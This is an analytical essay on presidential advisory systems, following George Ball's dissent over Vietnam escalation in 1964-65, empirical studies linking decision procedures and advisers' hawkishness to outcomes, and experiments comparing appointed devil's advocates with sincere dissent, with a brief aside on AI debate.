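William Bundy circulated a 42-page paper of his own on 19 October 1964. He said it contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, though it did not try to answer every argument of Ball's. Two of its five options relied on negotiation without any new military threat. In one, the United States would continue its programmes but tolerate talks among the Vietnamese themselves, and in the other it would start negotiations.

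A month later the range was narrower. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964) describes how Johnson heard the options on 19 November. Rusk said that the planners had three, and the first was a negotiated settlement on any terms they could get. Johnson asked to hear the three again, and William Bundy gave him a different list:

- **Option A:** continue as before, with reprisals for any further spectacular attacks by the Viet Cong.
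- **Option B:** a "hard/fast squeeze", meaning systematic attacks of increasing intensity on North Vietnam.
- **Option C:** a slow, controlled squeeze on the North, intended to bring about negotiations.

Rusk's negotiated settlement was missing from this list, and the memorandum does not record anyone remarking on the omission. McGeorge Bundy then mentioned a separate "devil's advocate" exercise, meant to make a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal, and said it had not advanced. Rusk and William Bundy replied that Ball had made some progress, although other assignments had kept him busy.

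McGeorge Bundy also told Johnson that officials were concentrating on Option C and would continue unless he said otherwise. Rusk promised that no option would gain irresistible momentum. Johnson's one recorded request about the planning was that the military take part before anyone made a firm decision.

James Thomson, the White House official who drafted this memorandum, became a critic of the war. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, wrote that Johnson's advisers had offered the president one real option and two "phony" ones, which amounted to "blowing up the world" and "scuttle-and-run". His memorandum supports only part of this. Option A continued the existing policy, and William Bundy had left withdrawal off the list. But Thomson was right that the arrangement favoured the middle course. Option C, the gradual bombing of another country, could look moderate between a policy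 that was already failing and a rapid air campaign. It would have been the second most warlike of four options if the list had included withdrawal.

*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, part of the Defense Department's own history of the war, found that officials rejected withdrawal almost without considering it, decided against massive force, and dropped fallback positions before fully exploring them. Some of Johnson's senior advisers apparently believed that measured doses of force would bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table on favorable terms. They greatly underestimated how much North Vietnam wanted to win.

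Harold Ford, the CIA's member of the working group, also had doubts, and sent his director a critique on 21 November. In *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*, Ford (1964) thought Option C was likely to bog down without a clear result, and asked whether the United States would then turn to harsher measures "in search of elusive victory". He wanted a stronger version of Option A examined properly. He also agreed with the planners that anything short of outright withdrawal would not necessarily do crucial damage to the American position in the Far East. But a director who read only Ford's covering note would have learned little about his doubts. The note, which three senior colleagues endorsed, called the papers generally sound and accepted that the United States needed a new course.

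The two sides had very unequal resources. William Bundy and John McNaughton, a senior official under McNamara, drafted the summary of the options, and the Office of the Historian's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* shows that they revised it twice after meetings in November. Ball had one special assistant, Thomas Ehrlich, to help him, and also had to attend to the rest of the State Department's business. A CIA record lists him as absent from the meeting where senior advisers received the working group's plan for immediate action. Alexander George wanted a custodian to lend staff to the weaker side in such a case. McGeorge Bundy told the president that the case for withdrawal was behind schedule, but there is no record that he offered Ball any help.

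### What happened to Hubert Humphrey

In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and Johnson ordered air strikes on the North. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey objected. George cites Townsend Hoopes, a former official, who wrote that the White House received Humphrey's views "with particular coldness" and excluded him from its inner councils for some months, until he decided to "get back on the team".

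Humphrey made his case in a memorandum ten days after the attack. According to Not Even Past, he warned that few Americans were eager for a large war and that expanding this one could hurt both Johnson's presidency and the Democrats. Moyers later said he gave the memorandum to Johnson, but there is no definite evidence that Johnson read it.

This argument might have mattered more to Johnson than Ball's did. Ball thought the public pressure Johnson feared most came from the hawkish right, which kept pushing him towards measures he was trying to resist. Humphrey, who had just won a national election alongside him, was telling him that the war itself was the greater political danger. Johnson lost the adviser best placed to dispute his fear of the right, and other officials could see what had happened to a vice-president who objected.

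### The meetings of July 1965

Ball still had access to Johnson. In April, Ball told Johnson that there might be a chance to move the contest "from the battlefield to the ballot", and Johnson asked for a paper by the end of the afternoon. Ball then worked on a detailed plan for two weeks with Dean Acheson. Ehrlich took it secretly to the American embassy in Saigon, where the senior diplomats said it would be awkward even to raise with the South Vietnamese government. Johnson's interest was not enough, because the plan needed the cooperation of people who disliked it.

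In June General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for 44 battalions, 34 of them American. On 1 July Johnson received four papers with different recommendations. McNamara wanted a large expansion. Ball, in *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, told Johnson that the South Vietnamese were losing and that nobody could assure him of victory, however many troops he sent. Ball proposed sending no more troops, limiting the role of those already there, and negotiating a way out.

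According to Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, McGeorge Bundy wrote to Johnson that he would want to "listen hard" to Ball "and then reject his proposal". When Johnson telephoned McNamara the next morning, he said that the advisers' papers had depressed him and asked whether the United States could be sure of winning even if it did everything it could. McNamara did not answer that question, though he answered others at length. He said that the advisers had deliberately not compromised, so that Johnson could see the full range of their views.

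The main discussion was on 21 July. Johnson's aide Jack Valenti took the notes, which the Office of the Historian published as *Notes of Meeting*. Before Johnson came in, his advisers were already discussing how to announce the troop increase, and one of the Bundy brothers suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a "statement of total unanimity". McNamara proposed adding about 100,000 troops to the 75,000 in Vietnam and calling up 235,000 reservists.

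Johnson asked whether anyone opposed the plan. Ball said he foresaw "a perilous voyage" but would be committed if Johnson went ahead. When Johnson pressed him for an alternative, Ball said the United States could take its losses, let the South Vietnamese government fall apart and negotiate, which would probably end in a communist takeover. Johnson asked whether they could discuss this fully. Ball replied, "We have discussed it. I have had my day in court." Johnson told him he had pointed out the danger without proposing another course, and gave him the afternoon to propose one. Johnson also said that, as things stood, he thought losing would be more dangerous than risking more troops.

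Ball began the afternoon by saying that the United States could not win, that the war would be long, and that China might enter it. He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public opinion during the Korean War, and argued that the pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam would grow as casualties rose. He suggested that the least harmful way out was to make demands the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that South Vietnam would then come under North Vietnamese control. He discussed the likely effects on Thailand, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and Japan, and thought Thailand would be the main problem.

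Johnson asked whether other countries would call America a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball said it would be worse for the world's mightiest power to fail to defeat guerrillas. The others mostly argued about what would follow a withdrawal:

- McGeorge Bundy thought that much of Ball's analysis was correct but that it ignored the enemy's losses. He said a withdrawal would be a radical change without enough evidence for it, and would alarm the world.
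- Rusk said that if communist governments saw America abandon a commitment, he did not know where they would stop.
- Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. He also argued that American forces could rely on the country's seaports and would not have to spend all their time in the jungle.

Johnson had asked McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to "seriously ponder" whether Western soldiers could win a jungle war without good intelligence. Valenti's notes, which may be incomplete, record no answer from either man and show the discussion ending on how to handle the press. Johnson's question was the most important factual one of the day. A custodian in George's sense would have made sure someone other than the plan's supporters investigated it.

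McGeorge Bundy told the meeting that he agreed with the main thrust of McNamara's plan, then said that it was "the function of my staff to argue both sides". According to William Bundy's recollection, McNamara and Rusk also had the advantage of meeting Johnson privately between the two sessions, though no other record of that meeting has been found.

Johnson consulted more people over the next few days, including the Joint Chiefs. On 28 July he announced that American forces in Vietnam would rise to 125,000 at once, with more to follow. He did not call up the reserves, although McNamara had wanted him to. The number of American troops in Vietnam eventually passed 540,000.

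### The premise that few challenged

Ball lost mainly because his colleagues would not accept withdrawal. When he objected to a proposal, McNamara would ask what he would do instead, and Ball would reply that they should cut their losses and get out. Ball recalled that nobody found this acceptable at the time. In a March 1965 memorandum, McNaughton gave avoiding a humiliating defeat 70 per cent of the weight among American aims in Vietnam, and a better life for the South Vietnamese only 10 per cent. Evidence that the war would be hard to win gave anyone with those priorities no reason to leave.

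McNamara's July paper also gave three options (*Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*). The United States could withdraw on the best terms available, stay at about 75,000 troops while its position probably weakened, or expand substantially. Unlike William Bundy, McNamara included withdrawal, which was Ball's choice, but he described it as cutting American losses. For a reader who had already ruled out defeat, only expansion offered any prospect of avoiding it.

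Johnson later explained his decision in much the same terms as Rusk and Lodge had used. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he wrote that he was convinced a retreat would open the path to a third world war. Ball had tried to answer this fear country by country, but these were one man's estimates, made in an afternoon, of how countries across Asia would react. Johnson had no independent study to set against the other advisers' predictions, and Ball's own forecasts were not always right. Ball's January 1966 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* warned that sustained bombing would more than likely bring war with China, probably within six to nine months. Johnson read the warning and resumed the bombing, and China did not go to war with the United States. An overseer in Johnson's position could not simply have known to believe Ball.

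### The domesticated dissenter

Thomson thought the White House had neutralised its doubters by making them comfortable. Once Ball began expressing doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak periodically, and then felt they had given the other side a full hearing. Thomson counted himself among these doubters. His superior called him "my favorite dove", which Thomson admitted gave him a feeling of dignity and acceptance. Johnson is said to have greeted Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

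Ball sincerely dissented, so the label "devil's advocate" was wrong, but other evidence confirms that he had acquired the role. Thomson's memorandum of November 1964 already contains the phrase. Around the middle of 1965, after a group of elder statesmen had urged Johnson to take a hard line, he asked Ball, "All right, George, what's your contrary opinion?" Johnson also used to say that if there were a thirty-day bombing pause, Ball would be sure to argue against resuming the bombing at the end of it.

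Thomson was guessing when he wrote that Ball "felt good" after speaking. After the meeting with the elder statesmen, Ball told Acheson and others that they reminded him of buzzards on a fence, letting young men die. Johnson didn't ignore Ball, who said that Johnson would quote his memoranda by page number from memory and ask him to defend them. Two or three times Johnson told the others that Ball was right and that he would not approve their proposal, but he approved it a couple of weeks later as the pressure grew.

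Calvert's model of biased advice helps to explain why Ball's objections had so little influence. If an adviser opposes every escalation, the president learns almost nothing from his opposition about whether the next one is worse than the last. Ball also gave reasons, which the model leaves out, but busy colleagues could discount these too once they knew what he would conclude.

The same model fits the events of March 1968, after a large communist offensive. Johnson's outside advisers met again, and several who had supported the war now said he must lower his aims. McGeorge Bundy, who had left the government, told Johnson that he now agreed with George Ball. Ball thought Acheson's change of mind shook Johnson most. Better information may have mattered as much, because the group had heard briefings that Ball found far more honest than the usual ones.

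Ball had to make concessions to keep being heard. In the LBJ Library interview, he described his memoranda as "a rearguard action". He stopped contesting decisions that Johnson had already made, because he would have lost his credibility with his colleagues by contesting them. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official gives way on one issue so that people will listen to him on the next. In his later memoranda, Ball therefore accepted much that he had opposed in the first. Thomson conceded that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept silent or resigned earlier, and Ball also believed that he had slowed it.

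### Eisenhower's decision in 1954

President Eisenhower had faced a similar choice when communist forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed American air strikes, but Eisenhower did not order them. The political scientists John Burke and Fred Greenstein compare him with Johnson in *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989). In their account, Eisenhower's advisers debated one another in regular, well-prepared National Security Council meetings, and he also consulted people informally. Johnson's advisers wrote many papers but seldom debated their differences in person.

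The opponents of intervention also had more standing in 1954. General Ridgway was the Army's chief of staff, and his officers could work out how many soldiers and supplies a war would need. Ball's knowledge of Vietnam came largely from the 1950s, when he was a lawyer for French government agencies and heard their hopeful plans. George thought Ridgway's known opposition might have influenced the debate even before Ridgway submitted his study.

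Yet Eisenhower's decision, which looks wise in retrospect, followed the vigorous but poorly informed debate that George described. He was also a former general, and had told his council in January 1954 that a war in Indochina would absorb American troops "by divisions". Congressional leaders, including Senator Lyndon Johnson, wanted allies to join any intervention, and Britain refused.

Eisenhower could also stay out without withdrawing any American combat troops or abandoning a promise that three presidents had made. Burke and Greenstein give weight to the presidents' personal qualities and political circumstances as well as to their advisory systems. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much Eisenhower's better meetings contributed to his decision.

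### Could a better structure have helped?

Historians and political scientists disagree about what went wrong, and a better advisory system could have corrected more under some of their explanations than under others. David Barrett, in *Uncertain Warriors* (1993), argues that Johnson heard a wide variety of advice and that the image of a president trapped by a few hawks is misleading. In *Interview with Bill D. Moyers, 1981* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Moyers recalled that Johnson often listened to the Senate leader Mike Mansfield, who warned him about the possible consequences. Ball remembered Clark Clifford, a close friend of Johnson's, saying in mid-1965 that the war would destroy the administration.

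If Barrett is right, adding more dissenters would have achieved little. A custodian might still have helped by getting the dissenters' objections examined, starting with Johnson's unanswered question about jungle warfare.

Gelb and Betts (1979) argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* that the decision-making system worked and the goal was at fault. Officials knew what was possible in Vietnam and what it would take, and they chose middle courses in pursuit of a goal that nearly everyone shared, stopping the spread of communism. This fits Ball's story of asking William Bundy what chance a proposed escalation had and being told 10 or 15 per cent. Ball thought it absurd to go ahead on those odds, but they may be good enough for someone who believes that defeat would be a catastrophe.

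On this view, better forecasts of the fighting would not have changed the decision. An independent study of what would happen if South Vietnam fell might have changed it, since Ford and Ball both doubted the usual answer. But the goal had wide support in Congress and among the public, and a president who came to doubt it would still have had to persuade them.

Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) gives the least reason to think that a better procedure would have changed the decisions. Logevall argues that Johnson had real alternatives, that many allies and senior Democrats doubted the case for war, and that Johnson chose war largely to protect his own and the country's credibility. A president who has made that choice can use a dissenter to show that he considered the alternative. Ball disagreed about the motive and insisted that the push towards escalation "never came from Lyndon Johnson".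 But Johnson did not simply follow his advisers. *No Good Choices*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences essay by a former member of his staff, maintains that he overruled his officials whenever he thought they were mistaken. His refusal to call up the reserves is an example.

In his interview with the LBJ Presidential Library (1969), McGeorge Bundy imagined Johnson telling his advisers in 1965 that he was going with Ball against Rusk, even though Johnson knew that McNamara and Bundy were closer to Rusk's view. Johnson would have had to reject the judgement of all three, and Bundy's note had advised him not to.

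A better process would probably have had its best chance of changing the decisions in November 1964. Johnson had just won a landslide, the sustained bombing had not begun, and a properly staffed case for withdrawal could have gone to him alongside the other options. By July 1965, Johnson had read Ball's papers, questioned him closely and given him an afternoon to make his case, so a fairer hearing would have added less.

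## Do better advisory processes lead to better outcomes?

Political scientists who compared many foreign policy decisions found that leaders with better procedures tended to get better results, but they have not shown that the procedures caused the results. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that the views of the advisers who speak in a president's meetings affect what he decides, which can improve or worsen the decision.

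### Nineteen crises

Critics called Janis's work on groupthink circular because he knew how each case had ended before he looked for signs of groupthink in it. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, used a stricter method. They examined how presidents made decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975, looking for seven symptoms of defective decision-making that Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann had listed ten years earlier. The symptoms include overlooking alternatives, searching poorly for information and failing to examine the risks of the preferred option. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict.

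Crises handled with many symptoms of faulty decision-making tended to turn out worse for American interests and were more likely to increase conflict. Rating the two outcomes separately made sense because a president can end a dispute by giving up something his country values. Counting symptoms is cruder, because it gives a minor lapse the same weight as a fatal one. Before the Bay of Pigs, for example, the CIA was allowed to judge its own plan, and that single fault caused much of the failure.

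Nineteen cases also leave a wide margin of error. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a strong correlation of 0.6 between faulty procedure and bad outcomes across 19 crises would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true correlation anywhere from 0.2 to 0.83, so procedure might matter a great deal or only a little.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, raised the more basic problem that the sources were incomplete. He used new evidence to re-examine the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, and questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. One misjudged case in 19 would probably not eliminate the overall pattern, but if the researchers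 misjudged the crisis with the best records, they may well have misjudged others too.

Such errors probably aren't random, because most people who write about a crisis know how it ended. Participants like to remember careful discussion after a success, and historians look for ignored warnings after a disaster. This makes the errors matter more than random ones would.

Suppose that procedure does not affect how crises end. Twenty crises ended well and 20 ended badly, and presidents ran ten in each group well. Now suppose that the published accounts describe three of the badly run successes as well run, and three of the well-run failures as badly run. A researcher who relies on these accounts will count 20 well-run crises, 13 of which ended well, and 20 badly run ones, seven of which ended well. Good procedure will seem to raise the chance of success from 35 to 65 per cent. Asking outside experts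 to rate the outcomes does not prevent this, because the bias is in the accounts of the process.

### A larger set of decisions

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the process from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Situational factors, such as stress and shortage of time, mattered very little. The structure of the group and how it handled information were both significantly related to national interests and the level of conflict. If this relationship is causal, presidents could improve outcomes by reorganising their advisers, even in crises they didn't choose.

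Schafer and Crichlow's *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* later extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations and added the leader's personality. The book has 37 explanatory variables, according to *Group Thinking*, a review by Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat. Only one of the 11 situational variables was statistically significant. The group's structure and procedures again mattered, although some of the individual variables did not. Fulton singled out distrust of other people's motives as the leader's trait that consistently harmed the process.

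When a study has almost as many variables as cases, some of its results may be due to chance. Testing 37 irrelevant variables against two outcomes would produce about four significant results out of 74. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, in which procedure mattered in both studies and the situation hardly mattered.

Hindsight could produce that pattern, though. A coder can usually establish how much time a president had, or what his allies wanted, without thinking about how the crisis ended. Deciding whether his advisers searched properly for information takes more judgement, and knowing the outcome can influence that judgement.

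Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge that they studied only one side of each dispute, although the adversary's decisions also affect how it ends. Kennedy's advisers would have a much worse reputation if Khrushchev had sent his ships through the blockade.

### Presidents choose their own procedures

Even with perfect records, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of an advisory system, because presidents are not assigned one at random. A president who runs a balanced debate may also be a better negotiator or a better judge of generals. Schafer and Crichlow themselves conclude that leaders with political skill, self-confidence and a high need for power are more likely to get good outcomes. If those leaders also run better meetings, the meetings will appear to improve outcomes more than they do.

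The problem itself can also influence the procedure. When a president has several workable options, his advisers can compare them, and he will probably do reasonably well with any of them. When every option is bad, his advisers may stop looking early because there is little to find. The finding that the situation matters little counts against this explanation, but variables such as the level of threat may not capture how hard a problem was. In July 1965, for example, no procedure could have given Johnson an attractive option in Vietnam.

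Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but with 39 cases they can adjust for only a few at once. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* attributes the lack of rigorous tests in this field to limited data, and calls on scholars to code decision-making across many more cases. Researchers could also reduce hindsight bias by coding each process only from documents written before the outcome. Coders who did not know the outcome would be even better, but they would be hard to find for famous crises.

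### Who speaks affects what the president decides

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) asked whether presidents made more conflictual decisions, from threats to the use of force, when hawkish advisers did more of the talking. This avoided some of the difficulties above because they did not have to judge whether the decisions turned out well.

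The study's dataset covers 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people.

Jost and colleagues estimated the hawkishness of the people in the meetings from Cold War surveys, because scoring them by what they said there would have been circular. In the surveys, members of the American foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on subjects such as containing communism by force. The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate how the answers varied with characteristics such as party, decade of birth, education, and military or diplomatic experience, and then to predict a score for each participant in the meetings. They adjusted the scores of senior participants because the parties' positions had changed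 over the period.

These scores are rough because two officials with the same background get nearly the same score even if they disagree about everything. But random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Hindsight is also much less likely to bias the scores than a historian's judgment of how well a president ran his meetings.

The meetings involved real deliberation. In a random sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or advice, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some debate. Advisers mostly argued as their backgrounds predicted. A participant at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than one at the 20th. On average, hawks did not counsel restraint, although such advice from them might be especially persuasive, and Calvert's model suggests that a president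 should take particular notice of it.

The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, 702 of them conflictual and 248 cooperative. For each meeting, Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. They then estimated how many conflictual decisions a meeting would produce if one factor moved from its lowest to its highest value while the others stayed at their averages:

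| Factor | Decisions per meeting at its lowest | Decisions per meeting at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' hawkishness, weighted by how often each spoke | 0.136 | 0.420 |
| President's hawkishness | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| American military and economic strength | 0.203 | 0.315 |

The most hawkish mix of voices produces about three times as many conflictual decisions as the most dovish. Few presidents would see a swing that large, but the same estimates imply that a shift a quarter of that size would raise the number of conflictual decisions by about a third. The president's own hawkishness made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that a president's views don't matter, because the sample has only eight presidents and one unusual president could distort the result.

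A president who wants a confrontation might simply surround himself with hawks, and then the advisers would be a symptom of his intentions. Jost and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- They compared meetings under the same president, which removes lasting differences between presidents. The effect was about the same size.
- They adjusted for the topics under discussion, the number of people from each department and how often other countries had recently challenged the United States.
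- They compared appointments, and found between 5.6 and 27 times as much variation in hawkishness within administrations as between them. Hawkish presidents did not simply hire hawks.
- They repeated the analysis of formal meetings using only the council's principal members, who have to attend whether or not the president wants their views.
- They set the meetings aside and compared months. The United States entered more militarised disputes when its senior advisers were more hawkish.

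These checks make it hard to dismiss the result as presidents choosing who attends, but they are not as good as random assignment. A president who comes to expect a confrontation halfway through his term may replace a dovish secretary with a hawkish one. Neither comparing meetings under the same president nor comparing months would remove this effect.

If the result is right, whoever chooses the participants influences the decision, even without recommending anything. This includes an overseer who thinks he is only collecting opinions. The kind of custodian George wanted would have to watch who talks as well as who attends, because the same group can lean in different directions depending on who dominates the discussion.

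A conflictual decision may be the right one, so a count of such decisions doesn't show whether a more hawkish or more dovish mix of advisers improves decisions. The count also ignores their severity. Kennedy's blockade and the air strike he held back would presumably each count as one conflictual decision.

The study also provides little evidence for or against George's theory, because the researchers measured the average view in the room and not the range of views. A meeting of moderates and a meeting split evenly between hawks and doves can have the same average, but George would have expected the split meeting to serve the president better.

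### What each agency tells the president

*Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) tested the common claim that officials argue for their department's interests, with diplomats favouring talks and the Pentagon favouring force. It compared the positions of civilian officials from the State and Defense departments on 61 occasions between Eisenhower's presidency and Carter's when a president considered using force. Defense was more aggressive in 18 cases and State in 15, and they did not differ substantially in the other 28.

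William Rogers, Nixon's Secretary of State, opposed bombing Cambodia in 1969, and Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, approved. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented. Schub's comparison leaves out military officers, so it does not show that generals and diplomats want the same things.

The departments differed more in the information they gave. Schub collected 5,404 contributions from memos and meetings. He sorted 475 passages by hand into those about an adversary's military, such as the size and location of its forces, and those about its politics, such as its unity and willingness to keep fighting. He then trained a computer program on these passages to classify the rest.

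Advice from Defense officials and the Joint Chiefs was mainly political in 21 per cent of cases, and advice from the State Department was mainly political more than twice as often. For example, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State officials considered how the Soviets would react and how North Korea would respond to diplomacy.

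State Department officials also expressed more doubt than other advisers. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6 per cent of their advice and 5.0 per cent of everyone else's. The gap was small, but it was wider when each department spoke about its own speciality. Schub attributes the gap partly to the subject, since an adversary's politics are usually harder to observe than its forces, and partly to diplomats' expertise in recognising what they do not know. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, for example, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. Thomas Mann of the State Department pointed out that the loyalties of the troops outside the capital were "still uncertain".

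An overseer who trusts the most confident adviser may be favouring the one with the easier subject. If he leaves an agency out, he may lose its doubts as well as its facts. Schub suggests that this happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when President George W. Bush sidelined the State Department and arguably heard less about the risks of disorder after the war. But Schub measured only what advisers told presidents, not what presidents did with the information or whether it led to better results.

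A leader may also hear too little because of how his government works. Drawing on Tyler Jost's research into the institutional origins of miscalculation, Schub argues that a leader whose advisory process leaves him poorly informed may blunder into a conflict. He can miscalculate even when someone in his government has the information he needs. Jost and colleagues give China in the early years under Deng Xiaoping as an example of institutions that kept advisers out of decisions.

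### When disagreement stops helping

Leaving people out may be dangerous, but Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne think that inviting everyone to argue can also go wrong. They study polythink, which they put at the opposite end of a scale from groupthink. Its signs include leaks, confusion, compromises that satisfy nobody and failure to decide. They recommend the middle of the scale. Schafer and Crichlow similarly prefer a balance between cohesion and contrarian input, and reject Janis's view that reducing a group's cohesion improves its decisions.

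Their account of the decision to invade Iraq suggests that a single scale is too simple. They describe Bush's group as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away", so its members fought one another but were cut off from outside views. Officials can argue bitterly over who will run an operation while all assuming it will succeed. An overseer in that position already has too much conflict but still lacks dissent, so adding people to the same quarrel would not help him.

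How a group handles its disagreements may matter more than how many it has. *Effects of Group Conflict on Foreign Policy Decisions* starts from this assumption, and George's system is based on much the same idea.

Hindsight can also bias the labels, because observers can call a divided group's process multiple advocacy if it decided well and polythink if it decided badly. Kennedy's ExComm repeated itself, changed its mind and let a Soviet tanker pass while members were still talking. If war had followed, historians might now treat the ExComm as a standard case of polythink.

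To test the idea fairly, researchers would have to define polythink by signs that appear before the outcome. They could record whether advisers answered one another's objections, whether the president received distinct options, and whether he decided while those options were still open. An overseer can look for the same signs while his advisers are still arguing.

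## Should an opponent be assigned a side?

Groups of people tend to produce better plans when someone has to argue against the favoured plan than when everyone works towards agreement. A person who really disagrees prompts more ideas than someone appointed to disagree, even if both use the same words. In AI debate, researchers usually assign the sides, so one model may have to defend an answer it would not have given. Letting models choose or change sides avoids this, but if two models then agree on a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it.

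### Appointed critics and rival plans

The Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Management researchers later adapted the idea for planning groups. In a typical version, half the group draws up a plan, the other half attacks it, and the planners revise it until both halves can accept it. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critics must also offer a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the two halves debate both plans.

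Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which a group discusses a problem freely until it agrees. They had groups analyse a business case, then assessed the quality of each group's recommendations and of the assumptions it uncovered. Both methods beat consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the decision. These attitudes may also matter to a president who needs his advisers to carry out a policy.

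Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of organised conflict made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average as individuals, while consensus groups did not. Conflict seems to have helped the groups use abilities their members already had.

It is less clear which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found, contrary to the 1986 result, that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though it took longer. An experiment with about a dozen groups per method has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, more than one standard deviation, so contradictory results are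 not surprising.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the studies of real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad also noticed that the organisations had leaders and the experimental groups did not. Most of this evidence is therefore about people who argue and then decide together, so it is less informative about an overseer who listens to the argument and decides alone.

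Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments comes closer to the overseer's situation. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not.

Many of these studies measured how good a plan or its assumptions looked, but a thorough plan can still be wrong. The magazine CFO describes an experiment that compared students' choices with experts' earlier assessments. Business students imagined surviving a plane crash in the desert and chose which of 15 items to salvage. Groups that disagreed more at the start picked the right items almost twice as often as the others. But nobody had told these students to disagree. A divided group is more likely to include someone who already has the right answer, whereas appointing a critic in a unanimous group adds an objection but no knowledge.

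### The same words from a believer

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. In the first experiment, which Spirituality & Health describes, groups of four decided how much to pay an injured person for pain and suffering. Participants were separated by partitions and communicated by computer, and the experimenters had scripted everything the other members appeared to say. All the participants favoured a low award, below $150,000. Some then saw one member argue for a high award, and learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to argue this.

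Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts that supported their original position. Nemeth concludes that devil's advocates make people more sure of themselves, but she reports a comparison with people who faced sincere dissent. That comparison shows that an appointed critic was worse than a sincere one, but it doesn't show whether an appointed critic was worse than having no critic.

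Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went further. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, in which an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same prepared objections every time. The participants believed one of four things about her:

- She disagreed with them, and nobody had asked her to.
- She was playing devil's advocate, and they did not know her real opinion.
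- She was playing devil's advocate and really agreed with them.
- She was playing devil's advocate and really disagreed with them.

The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They came up with more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, whose effects did not differ from one another. Asking someone to argue a position removed the benefit of dissent, even when everyone knew she believed it.

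George Ball was in almost this position. He sincerely opposed the Vietnam War, but his colleagues called him the devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they cannot persuade a role-player. A president who wants to benefit from a dissenter should therefore avoid calling him a devil's advocate. But the experiment counted and graded ideas and did not test whether sincere dissent leads a group to the correct decision. Nemeth herself claims that dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is wrong.

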